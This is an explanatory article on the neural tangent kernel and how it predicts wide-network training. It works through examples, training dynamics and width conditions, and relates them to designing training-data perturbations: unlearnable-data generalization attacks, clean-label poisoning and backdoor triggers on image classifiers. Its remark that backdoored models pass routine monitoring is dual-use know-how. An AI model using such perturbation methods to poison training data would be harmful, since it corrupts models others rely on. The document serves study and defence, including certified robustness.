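# The neural tangent kernel as a model of wide-network training, and its use in designing training-data perturbations

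## What is the neural tangent kernel, and what does it have to do with altering training data?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing how a neural network's output at each would respond to small changes in the network's parameters. When the responses are similar, a training step on one input also changes the output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the measure and proved that, as the network's layers grow wider without bound, the NTK approaches a fixed function that can be written down before training starts. The result of training such a network can then be calculated without running the training. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used this calculation to find faint changes to a set of training images that would make networks trained on them fail on new images.

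### Networks, training and kernels

A neural network is a function, written f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The parameters θ are another list, often millions long, that determines what the function does with x. In the examples below, the output is a single number; a network that tells cats from dogs might give positive numbers for cats and negative ones for dogs. The network has one or more hidden layers between its input and output. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The width of a layer is the number of units in it.

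Training means adjusting θ to fit labelled examples. For an example with input x and label y, a loss function measures the error, and the squared loss ½(f(x; θ) − y)² is the easiest to handle. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from θ, where η is a small number called the learning rate, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often thousands of times.

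Kernels are a much older tool. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. The number has to be an inner product: turn each input into a list of features, multiply matching entries, add up. Kernel regression predicts from such similarities directly. Given training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the prediction at a new input x is

a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

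and the weights a₁ to aₙ come from requiring that the prediction equal the label at every training input. That is n linear equations in n unknowns, which a computer can solve in one go, with no descent and no random start.

### The definition, and why it measures influence

The NTK is the kernel whose features are the network's own derivatives. Let ∇f(x; θ) stand for the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every parameter (the parameters, not the pixels). Then

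K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ).

Why this inner product and not some other? Suppose one step of gradient descent uses a single example (x′, y′). By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′), so the step adds η(y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x′) to the parameters. If the step is small, the output at any other input x changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that shift:

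change in f(x) ≈ η · (y′ − f(x′)) · K(x, x′).

The learning rate and the error at x′ do not depend on x, so only K(x, x′) is specific to the pair. When K(x, x′) is large, training on x′ also changes the output at x by a large amount. When it is zero, the output at x does not change. RBC Borealis' tutorial *The Neural Tangent Kernel* explains that "tangent" refers to the straight-line approximation that the derivatives give of the network around its current parameters, and "kernel" refers to the inner product.

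None of this needs a wide network. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, a short research note, treats the influence of one data point on another as the interesting part of the idea, apart from the theory of infinite width. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, uses the NTK as a similarity measure specific to each model. For most of the trends it reports, it assumes that the relative influence of different examples stays fairly stable during training, which is a much weaker condition than a constant kernel. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026) uses a trained network's kernel as a proxy for how strongly one material in a dataset influences the prediction for another. The proxy involves no labels, because the label enters a training step only through the error.

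### A case worked by hand

A network with one hidden layer is small enough to do on paper. It has m hidden units and no biases (constant offsets):

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit i has a list of hidden weights wᵢ and one output weight vᵢ. Training adjusts all of these weights, which start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√m keeps the output from growing with the width. Take two inputs of length 1 with an angle φ between them.

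The derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is ReLU(wᵢ · x)/√m. With respect to wᵢ it is vᵢx/√m if the unit is active, meaning wᵢ · x is positive, and zero if it is not. Multiplying the derivatives at x by those at x′ and adding up gives

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ ReLU(wᵢ · x) ReLU(wᵢ · x′) + vᵢ² (x · x′) Aᵢ ],

where Aᵢ is 1 if unit i is active for both inputs and 0 otherwise. This is an average over hidden units, so as m grows it tends to an expected value.

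For the output weights that value is [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ] / 2π. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) gives it in closed form, using an integral that Cho and Saul had computed for earlier kernel methods. For the hidden weights a picture is enough. The square of vᵢ averages 1, and x · x′ is cos φ. What remains is the chance that a random w makes the unit active for both inputs. Only the direction of w within the plane of x and x′ matters. The directions that are active for x fill half a circle, those for x′ fill a half circle turned by φ, and the two overlap in an arc of π − φ out of 2π. So the hidden weights contribute (π − φ) cos φ / 2π, and the whole kernel is

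K(φ) = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / 2π.

| Angle between inputs | From the output weights | From the hidden weights | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Suppose the output at x′ is 0.5 too low and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on x′ raises the output there by 0.05. It also raises the output at an input 60° away by about 0.024, and at an input 90° away by 0.008. Past roughly 113° the kernel is slightly negative, so the same step lowers the output slightly. Exactly opposite inputs don't affect each other, because no hidden unit is active for both.

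(Published versions of this kernel differ by constant factors. The recursion in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2021) starts from a network with an extra √2 in front of each hidden layer, and for one hidden layer it gives exactly twice the values above. Little hangs on this: doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.)

### The infinite-width kernel and the empirical kernel

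The values in the table are for the infinite-width kernel, which is fixed, non-random and computable from the network's design alone. An actual network has an empirical kernel, which is the same inner product evaluated at the network's current weights.

Part of the gap between them is random, because an average over finitely many terms varies from one draw to the next. For the ReLU network above, the kernel of an input with itself has mean 1 and standard deviation √(3/m), which is about 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000. The rest of the gap comes from training. A neural network is not linear in its parameters, so its gradients change when its weights do, and the kernel changes with them. In a linear model f(x) = θ · x, by contrast, the gradient is always x, so the kernel stays x · x′ throughout training.

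Jacot and colleagues looked at both effects in networks of depth four, with inputs on the unit circle. They used ten random starts at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000, and plotted the kernel before training and after 200 steps. At width 500, the kernel varied more between starts and grew noticeably during training. At width 10,000, it stayed almost fixed. The average over starts was very close at the two widths, which is some reassurance that the infinite-width limit is informative about finite networks.

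Papers use "the NTK" for either kernel, so it helps to check which one is meant. Yuan and Wu compute with the infinite-width kernel, while the materials study uses the empirical kernel of a network after training. Infinite width also simplifies the kernel of a network with several outputs, such as one per class. In general, K(x, x′) is then a small table with an entry for every pair of outputs. In the limit, the entries for two different outputs become zero and the remaining entries all equal the same number, so each output behaves like a separately trained network.

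### Where the idea came from

The study of infinitely wide networks is older than the NTK. Radford Neal's work in the 1990s and several papers between 2016 and 2018 showed that a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process before training. Its outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, whose shape depends only on a covariance kernel. The bell curve arises because each output is the sum of many small contributions. For the ReLU network above, the covariance is exactly the output-weight column of the table.

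That kernel describes untrained networks and, as the supplement to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* points out, provides no link to what gradient descent does. Jacot and colleagues supplied that link with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which adds the contribution of the weights in the lower layers (here, the hidden-weight column) and governs how the network's outputs change during training. In a 2019 study of how well infinitely wide versions of standard image networks classify, Arora, Du and colleagues credit Jacot and colleagues with introducing the NTK, but note that it was implicit in some other papers of the time.

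### The vocabulary of altered training data

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training examples. Poisoning research that uses the NTK mostly concerns modification, where every image stays in the dataset but its pixel values change slightly. This change is called the perturbation. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to each example, usually a limit on the change to any one pixel. Yuan and Wu set the budget at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, so no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

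A perturbation is clean-label if it changes inputs and leaves their labels correct. Correct labels keep a company's published data useful to legitimate customers. An outside attacker may have no control over the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. In kernel regression, the labels appear only on the right-hand side of the linear equations, so a clean-label perturbation can affect predictions only through the similarities between inputs.

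A generalization attack, which security researchers call an availability attack, aims to make any model trained on the data perform badly on new data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual scenario, in which a data owner perturbs images before releasing them and an unauthorized user trains a network on them. The network may have excellent accuracy on the training set but misclassify clean images. The perturbed images are known as unlearnable data.

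A model with a backdoor has learned to associate a pattern, called the trigger, with a label the attacker chose. It performs normally unless the trigger appears. In the first attack of this kind, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on the image. The attacker also has to place the trigger in images the finished model will see, which is why NIST identifies backdoors as the only attacks that need control over both training and test data.

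Designing a training-data perturbation is a nested optimization problem, because how well a candidate change works depends on the model that training on the changed data would produce. The designer usually cannot train this target model, which someone else will later train on the perturbed data. Instead, the designer computes the perturbation using a substitute, called the surrogate model. Transfer is the degree to which the perturbation has its intended effect on the target model.

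The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much the designer knows about the target, but their usage varies. For NIST, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, beyond perhaps the model's answers to queries, and gray-box covers the range in between. Yuan and Wu apply the terms to the model alone. They use white-box for knowing the architecture and the exact weights after training, gray-box for knowing the architecture without the weights, and black-box for having no specific knowledge of the model. No data owner can be a white-box designer in this sense, because the network has not been trained yet. Yuan and Wu's black-box designer still knows the whole training set and by default perturbs all of it, and in this literature "black-box" often does not mean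 near-total ignorance.

### Who wants to know

Data owners see perturbation as self-defence. Yuan and Wu mention healthcare and music-streaming services, whose data could be used against their wishes to train a surveillance model or a music generator. The word "attack" is awkward here because the "attacker" is protecting their own data from a "victim" who trained on it without asking.

Attackers can use the same mathematics. According to NIST, an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Such an adversary may well prefer a backdoor to a generalization attack, which causes a large drop in accuracy that routine monitoring usually catches. A model with a backdoor can do well on every test that lacks the trigger.

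Defenders want to know the most that an attacker can achieve with a given perturbation budget. NIST describes many current defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a better attack may defeat them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a given prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. One existing kind of certified defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, which limits the damage that a few poisoned examples can do.

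### Changing the data inside the formula

For very wide networks, the NTK gives a formula for the result of training. We can differentiate this formula to find how the result changes when the training data change, instead of retraining the network for each change.

Moving one training input can change the sign of a prediction, even when the labels and the new input stay the same. Suppose we have two unit-length training inputs, one at 0° with label +1 and the other at 90° with label −1, and we use the ReLU kernel above to predict at 40°. The linear equations give weights of +1.19 and −1.19. The new input has similarity 0.698 to the first example and 0.586 to the second, so the prediction is 1.19 × (0.698 − 0.586), or about +0.13. If we move the second training input from 90° to 75°, its similarity to the new input rises to 0.751, the weights become +1.44 and −1.44, and the prediction becomes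 about −0.08. In the infinite-width limit, a network of this kind trained to convergence on each pair of examples would give these predictions on average over its random starting weights.

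## How does the kernel predict the course of training?

A training step on one example changes the network's output at another input in proportion to the kernel similarity between the two. If the kernel stays the same throughout training, a formula combines the effects of all the steps and gives the network's prediction at any input after any amount of training.

### From one step to an equation for the whole training set

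It is easier to work with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small and very frequent. The parameters then move continuously in time t. Take the squared loss summed over n training examples. By the chain rule, its gradient is the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) over the examples, so

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Each product ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) is a value of the kernel, which gives

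df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This is the one-example rule from before, added up over the training set. Now let x run through the training inputs themselves. Write f for the column of n outputs, y for the column of n labels, and K for the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Then

df/dt = −ηK(f − y).

If K is the empirical kernel at each moment, this equation is exact at any width, but it has no general closed-form solution when K changes during training. From here on, we treat K as fixed, which is accurate for very wide networks under conditions described in the next section.

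### Solving it

With K fixed, the error f − y changes at a rate proportional to itself. If there were only one training example, K would be a single number k and the error would shrink by the factor e^(−ηkt). For a matrix the answer has the same form, with e^(−ηKt) standing for the power series I − ηKt + (ηKt)²/2 − …, where I is the identity matrix. The training outputs at time t are

f_t = y + e^(−ηKt) (f₀ − y),

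where f₀ holds the outputs before training.

For a new input x, we add up the rate of change from time 0 to time t. The error at each moment is now known, and the integral of ηe^(−ηKs) from 0 to t is K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt)). Hence

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (y − f₀).

Here X stands for the n training inputs, K(X, X) is the matrix K written out in full, and K(x, X) is the row of n similarities between x and the training inputs. Under the usual random initialization the starting outputs average zero, so the average prediction over random starts is

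f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) y.

The factors on the right-hand side act on the labels from right to left. First, I − e^(−ηKt) turns the labels into the network's outputs on the training set at time t. The inverse matrix then turns those outputs into one weight per training example, and the row K(x, X) combines the weights into a prediction at x, as in kernel regression. The prediction depends on the learning rate and time only through their product, ηt.

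For several classes, y becomes a matrix with one column per class. Yuan and Wu use the mean prediction in this form. They compared its accuracy with that of an actual fully connected network over 10,000 training steps, and the two accuracy curves stayed close on both clean and perturbed images.

Real training takes separate steps, each of which multiplies the error by I − ηK. After s steps the factor is (I − ηK)ˢ, which is close to e^(−ηKs) when η is small. These formulas assume that the loss is summed over the n examples. Jacot and colleagues average it instead, which makes every rate n times smaller.

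### The network as a linear model

There is a second route to the same formula. Replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This linearized network is linear in its weights but still nonlinear in x. Its gradient with respect to the weights is ∇f(x; θ₀) whatever the weights are, so its kernel never changes and the solution above is exact at any width. Training it amounts to linear regression with one feature per parameter.

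*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* proves that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, a wide network stays close to its linearized version throughout training. As the network gets wider, the gap between their outputs shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

A wide network can learn even though its weights barely move. In the one-hidden-layer network of the previous section, with m hidden units, every derivative carries a factor of 1/√m. Each weight therefore moves by an amount of order 1/√m, which changes the output by an amount of order 1/m. The changes from the m units add up, so the total change in the output doesn't shrink as the width grows. The change in each unit does shrink, which is why the straight-line approximation remains accurate.

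### The end point is kernel regression

As t grows, e^(−ηKt) fades to zero, provided that all the eigenvalues of K are positive. What remains is

f_∞(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y.

The column K(X, X)⁻¹y solves the n linear equations that define kernel regression, so its entries are the weights a₁ to aₙ. Training to convergence gives, on average, the predictions of kernel regression with the NTK.

In the kernel model, a fully trained wide network performs kernel regression without regularization, or "ridgeless" regression. It therefore fits every training label exactly, including any that are wrong. The regularized version replaces K(X, X) with K(X, X) + ρI, where ρ > 0. This keeps the weights small, but the predictions then differ slightly from the training labels.

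### What the mean leaves out

A user trains one network, not the average of many. Its prediction differs from the mean by the random term

f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) f₀.

This term is the network's random starting output at x, minus the part that training removes. After full training, it is zero at every training input but not at other inputs, where its size depends on both the covariance kernel and the NTK.

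The spread of predictions over random starts can be larger than their mean. In the earlier example, moving one training input changed the mean prediction from +0.13 to −0.08. The standard deviations are 0.26 before the move and 0.19 after it, so the move cuts the share of networks with a positive prediction from about 70% to about 35%. This effect is substantial, but much weaker than the change of sign in the mean suggests. A designer who works with the mean shifts the centre of the distribution, and any one network's prediction may still have the other sign.

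The theory describes the distribution of network outputs across random starts well. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* compares the outputs of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192, with the predicted mean and variance, and both match throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of the unit circle, with ten random starts at each width, and found that the final spread was close to the theoretical one even at width 50.

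The mean is the most probable function given the labels, under a Gaussian process prior whose covariance is the NTK. But when all layers train, the distribution of trained networks is in general not the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model, so its spread is not necessarily a measure of justified uncertainty.

### Two training examples

The matrix exponential is easier to understand if we split the error into eigenvectors of K. An eigenvector v is a list of n numbers, one per training example, that K only rescales, so Kv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Because K is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any error is a sum of multiples of them. Each component of the error shrinks independently by a factor e^(−ηλt), where λ is its own eigenvalue.

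For two inputs 60° apart, the ReLU kernel from before gives a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.471 = 1.471, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.471 = 0.529. If the outputs start at zero, the error lies entirely along (1, 1) when the two labels are equal and entirely along (1, −1) when they are opposite.

| ηt | Error left, equal labels | Error left, opposite labels | Output at second input, labels 1 and 0 |
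|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 77% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 23% | 59% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 12% | 0.06 |

With equal labels, each example pushes the other's output the right way. With opposite labels, each undoes part of the other's progress. (With a learning rate of 0.1, ηt = 1 corresponds to ten actual steps, which would leave 20% and 58% of the error. The continuous approximation is decent but not perfect.)

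The last column covers labels of 1 and 0, a mixture of the two eigenvectors. The output at the second input starts at its correct value of zero, rises to 0.18 because the network learns the shared component first, and then falls back toward zero. So a network can be temporarily wrong about an example that it gets right at the start and end of training.

### Why smooth patterns come first

For an eigenvector v of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of vᵢvⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of examples. Similar inputs have large kernel values, which add to the sum when the inputs' entries in v have the same sign and subtract from it when the signs differ. A pattern that varies slowly across the inputs therefore has a large eigenvalue, and the network learns it quickly.

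Twelve training inputs spaced evenly around the unit circle make this concrete. By symmetry, the eigenvectors are waves around the circle, and the ReLU kernel gives these eigenvalues:

| Waves around the circle | Eigenvalue | ηt until 1% of the error is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 3.68 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0 | never |
| 4 | 0.14 | 33 |
| 5 | 0 | never |
| 6 (alternating signs) | 0.09 | 49 |

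The alternating pattern takes about 40 times as long to learn as the constant one. K has two zero eigenvalues because this network has no biases. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so the difference between the outputs at two opposite inputs is a linear function of the input. Patterns with three or five waves take opposite values at opposite inputs but are not linear, so no choice of weights can produce them. K therefore has no inverse, and training leaves those two components of the error unchanged. Adding biases removes the problem, because the infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network with biases has only positive eigenvalues on any set of distinct inputs, as Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*.

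This ordering is called spectral bias, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines it using the same eigenvector decomposition. The size of the effect depends on the network's activation function. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), eigenvalues fall off polynomially with frequency for activation functions like ReLU but exponentially for infinitely smooth ones, so networks with infinitely smooth activation functions learn fine detail extremely slowly.

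The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and these aren't always the smooth ones, because the eigenvalues depend on the data as well as the network. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors become pure waves when the kernel is fixed and the inputs are spread uniformly, for instance over a sphere. Photographs aren't spread uniformly. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is towards the main directions of variation in the dataset rather than towards smoothness. It describes how very deep networks in the linearized regime, when the data's correlations oscillate at some frequency, learn patterns near that frequency before slower ones.

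Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant pattern, which a network would learn about 42 times as fast as the second pattern. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a task whose error lay entirely along the second eigenvector. In theory the output should move in a straight line towards the target, and wider networks strayed less from that line. The narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training.

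### Early stopping

At time t the network has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of each component. Components with λ well above 1/(ηt) are almost fully fitted, and those with λ well below it are barely fitted. Stopping early therefore filters out components with small λ, much like the regularized regression mentioned above. That regression fits the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of each component, so 1/(ηt) corresponds roughly to ρ.

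Suppose the twelve labels on the circle follow a single wave, except for one that is wrong by some amount. This isolated error is an equal mixture of all twelve eigenvectors. By ηt = 2 the network has learned 99.8% of the wave, but its output at the mislabelled input has moved only about 45% of the way towards the wrong label. Jacot and colleagues use this as a theoretical motivation for early stopping, arguing that the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. But if the true labels depend on fine detail, stopping early loses signal as well as noise. Someone designing a perturbation also has to choose the time t, because it determines which patterns the modelled network has learned.

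### Soft-margin loss and the support vector machine

Squared loss is slightly odd for classification. If the label is +1 and the output is 3, the answer is right, yet the loss counts an error of 2, and training moves the output back toward 1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for labels of +1 and −1, avoids this because it is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier from the 1990s that combines hinge loss with a kernel. It minimizes C times the total hinge loss plus half the squared length of its weight vector, where the constant C sets how much errors cost relative to large weights. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, trained wide networks with a matching soft-margin loss: C times the total hinge loss, plus half the squared length of the last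 layer's weights. With the learning rate set to 1, their equation for the output is

df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum covers only the examples with yᵢ f(xᵢ) below 1. An SVM that uses the NTK as its kernel follows the same equation, so if both start from the same output they arrive at the same classifier.

The final prediction is again a weighted sum of similarities. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

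f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with each αᵢ between 0 and C.

The αᵢ have no closed formula, but they solve a standard quadratic optimization problem. For the two inputs 60° apart with opposite labels, both αᵢ equal 1/0.529 = 1.89 if C is at least that large, which gives the kernel-regression solution. If C is 1, both equal 1 and the outputs reach only ±0.529.

In larger datasets the two methods differ. Ridgeless regression gives nearly every example some weight, but an example that the SVM classifies correctly by more than the margin has αᵢ = 0 and drops out of the sum. Perturbing such an example has no effect on any prediction, as long as it stays beyond the margin. This is one reason the SVM version suits proofs about perturbed data, and Gosch and colleagues build their certificates on it.

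The experimental support is encouraging but small. Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer network and an SVM on 128 images of zeros and ones, and their outputs agreed closely, especially at larger widths. For a network of width m, they also give a bound on the gap of order (ln m)/√m, times factors that depend on the data and the strength of the penalty.

In the scaling that keeps the NTK finite, a penalty on the last layer alone pulls the output towards zero at the rate f/m rather than f, and this pull disappears as the network widens. Penalizing the distance of all the weights from their starting values avoids this problem. In the linearized network, this penalty contributes a pull proportional to f − f₀, and if the starting output is zero, the end point is exactly the SVM. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves for smooth losses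 that this penalty also keeps the kernel nearly constant.

### What cross-entropy loss takes away

Most image classifiers train with cross-entropy instead of either of these losses. For two classes, it is ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which shrinks as the output f(x) grows in the direction of the label y but never reaches zero, so no finite output minimizes it.

As a result, the theory can't predict where training ends. Yu and colleagues proved that, however wide the network, its empirical kernel at some point in training differs from the infinite-width kernel by at least a fixed amount, which depends on the training data but not on the width. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its eigenvalues would stay above some positive number, and the network's outputs on the training data would grow without bound. The weights would then have to grow without bound, and so would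 the kernel, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed close to its limit. In their experiments the kernel drifted steadily, both for six points on a circle and for a network classifying MNIST digits as odd or even over 100,000 passes through the data. They leave open whether the kernel tends to infinity.

The result concerns very long training. Early in training, the kernel of a wide network stays close to its limit under cross-entropy too, and if training stops soon enough, it may never reach the point where the kernel departs from that limit.

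Plenk and colleagues identify two remedies. One is the penalty on distance from the starting weights. The other is label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% so that a finite output is optimal. On the odd-or-even task, a penalty of strength 0.01 kept the kernel almost constant even in a fairly narrow network. With label smoothing alone, the kernel stabilized only after moving noticeably from its starting value.

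Under cross-entropy, the outputs have no convenient formula in t, even with a fixed kernel. The error is a nonlinear function of the output, so the eigenvector components no longer evolve separately, and one has to step through the equation numerically. Finding the end point requires solving a system of nonlinear equations instead of a linear one. Yuan and Wu keep squared loss in their surrogate to avoid these difficulties, although several of the networks they try to mislead, including the standard image classifiers ResNet18 and DenseNet121, train with cross-entropy.

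## Under what conditions does the approximation hold?

The prediction formulas treat the kernel as fixed, so they are accurate only if it changes little during training. The kernel changes less in wider networks, provided that the output has the right scaling, the training steps are small and a few other conditions hold.

### Why a wide network's kernel barely moves

Training moves each weight of a one-hidden-layer network of width m by an amount of order 1/√m, but the weight vector as a whole moves a distance of about √(m × 1/m) = 1, however wide the network is. It has to move that far because the output must change by a fixed amount to fit the labels, and the length of the gradient does not grow with the width. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that the small change in each weight therefore does not explain why the gradients stay nearly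 the same.

The curvature of the network's output shrinks as the width m grows. The Hessian describes this curvature. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of weights, and it determines how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Liu and colleagues calculate it for a network with a single input number x, a smooth activation function σ and output weights vᵢ fixed at +1 or −1. Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the second derivative for two different weights is zero. For a single weight it is vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. The curvature in any direction is therefore at most of order 1/√m. The entries of the gradient are also of order 1/√m, but there are m of them, so the sum of their squares is of order 1.

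The kernel can change by at most about the curvature times the distance the parameters move, and this product is of order 1/√m for a network of width m. At width 10,000, the bound is roughly 1%, up to constant factors. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks with a linear output layer.

### The argument for one hidden layer

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the argument from second derivatives does not apply directly. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) use a different argument in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They fix the output weights at +1 or −1, train the hidden weights with squared loss, and use n training inputs of length 1. The kernel of two inputs is then their inner product times the fraction of hidden units that are active for both. It changes only when a unit switches on or off for one of the inputs.

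Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel matrix stays above λ/2. Then the training error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt/2).
2. Each hidden unit's weights move at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the current error. Because the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance is finite, of order √n × (initial error) / (λ√m).
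3. A unit can switch for a given input only if its weights started close to the switching point. If no unit's weights move further than R, the chance of a switch is at most about 0.8R. For R = 0.01, fewer than 1% of the units can switch.
4. With so few switches the kernel matrix hardly changes, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2.

Du and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to avoid circularity, since step 4 proves what step 1 assumed. If the eigenvalue ever dropped too low, there would be a first moment at which it did. Until then the assumption would hold, so the weights could not have moved far enough to cause the drop. The argument works if the distance in step 2 is below a threshold of order λ/n², which a large enough m guarantees.

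Solving for m gives a required width of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of a bad random initialization. Training the output weights as well increases this width by only a logarithmic factor.

### The main theorems

Jacot and colleagues had already proved that, for networks of any depth, the kernel stays constant during training as width goes to infinity. Their theorem requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, though they doubt that this restriction is necessary. The proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, and the result covers any fixed training time. It gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to calculate how wide a finite network must be for the approximation to hold.

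*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows that when all hidden layers have the same width m, the kernel changes by at most order 1/√m. The output gap in the previous section has a bound of the same order, and both bounds hold for all time.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a trained ReLU network's prediction at a new input is within any chosen ε of kernel regression's prediction if the network is wide enough. They multiply the network's output by a small constant so that the random starting output is close to zero. The rest of the network must then produce correspondingly larger values to fit the labels, so the weights move further during training and the network must be wider to compensate.

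| Result | Network | Wide enough | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Any depth, smooth activation | Infinite, one layer after another | Any fixed time |
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) | Unlimited |
| *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* | Any depth, smooth activation, equal widths | Above a threshold that grows as 1/λ⁴ | Unlimited |
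| Arora and colleagues | Any depth, ReLU, equal widths, small output multiplier | Polynomial in n, depth, 1/λ and 1/ε | Unlimited |

The kernel can change less during training than the proven bound allows. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* reports an experiment with three-hidden-layer ReLU networks, trained on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps, in which the change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/m. The random difference between a network's kernel at initialization and the infinite-width kernel falls only as 1/√m. For a wide network, most of the error in using the infinite-width kernel therefore comes from random initialization rather than training.

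### Why the guaranteed widths are impractical

In Du and colleagues' setting, a random unit is active for a given input half the time, so every diagonal entry of the infinite-width kernel matrix is ½. The average eigenvalue is therefore ½, so the smallest, λ, is at most ½. Even if λ were ½, n⁶/λ⁴ would be about 48 million for 12 training examples and about 2.5 × 10²⁹ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ignoring δ and the constant factor.

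The threshold in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* includes the term (18K³R/λ²)². R bounds the initial error, and K, which must exceed 1, bounds the size of the gradients and how fast they change. With K and R close to 1 and λ at 0.1, the term is about 3.2 million. It grows with the sixth power of K, so doubling K raises it to over 200 million.

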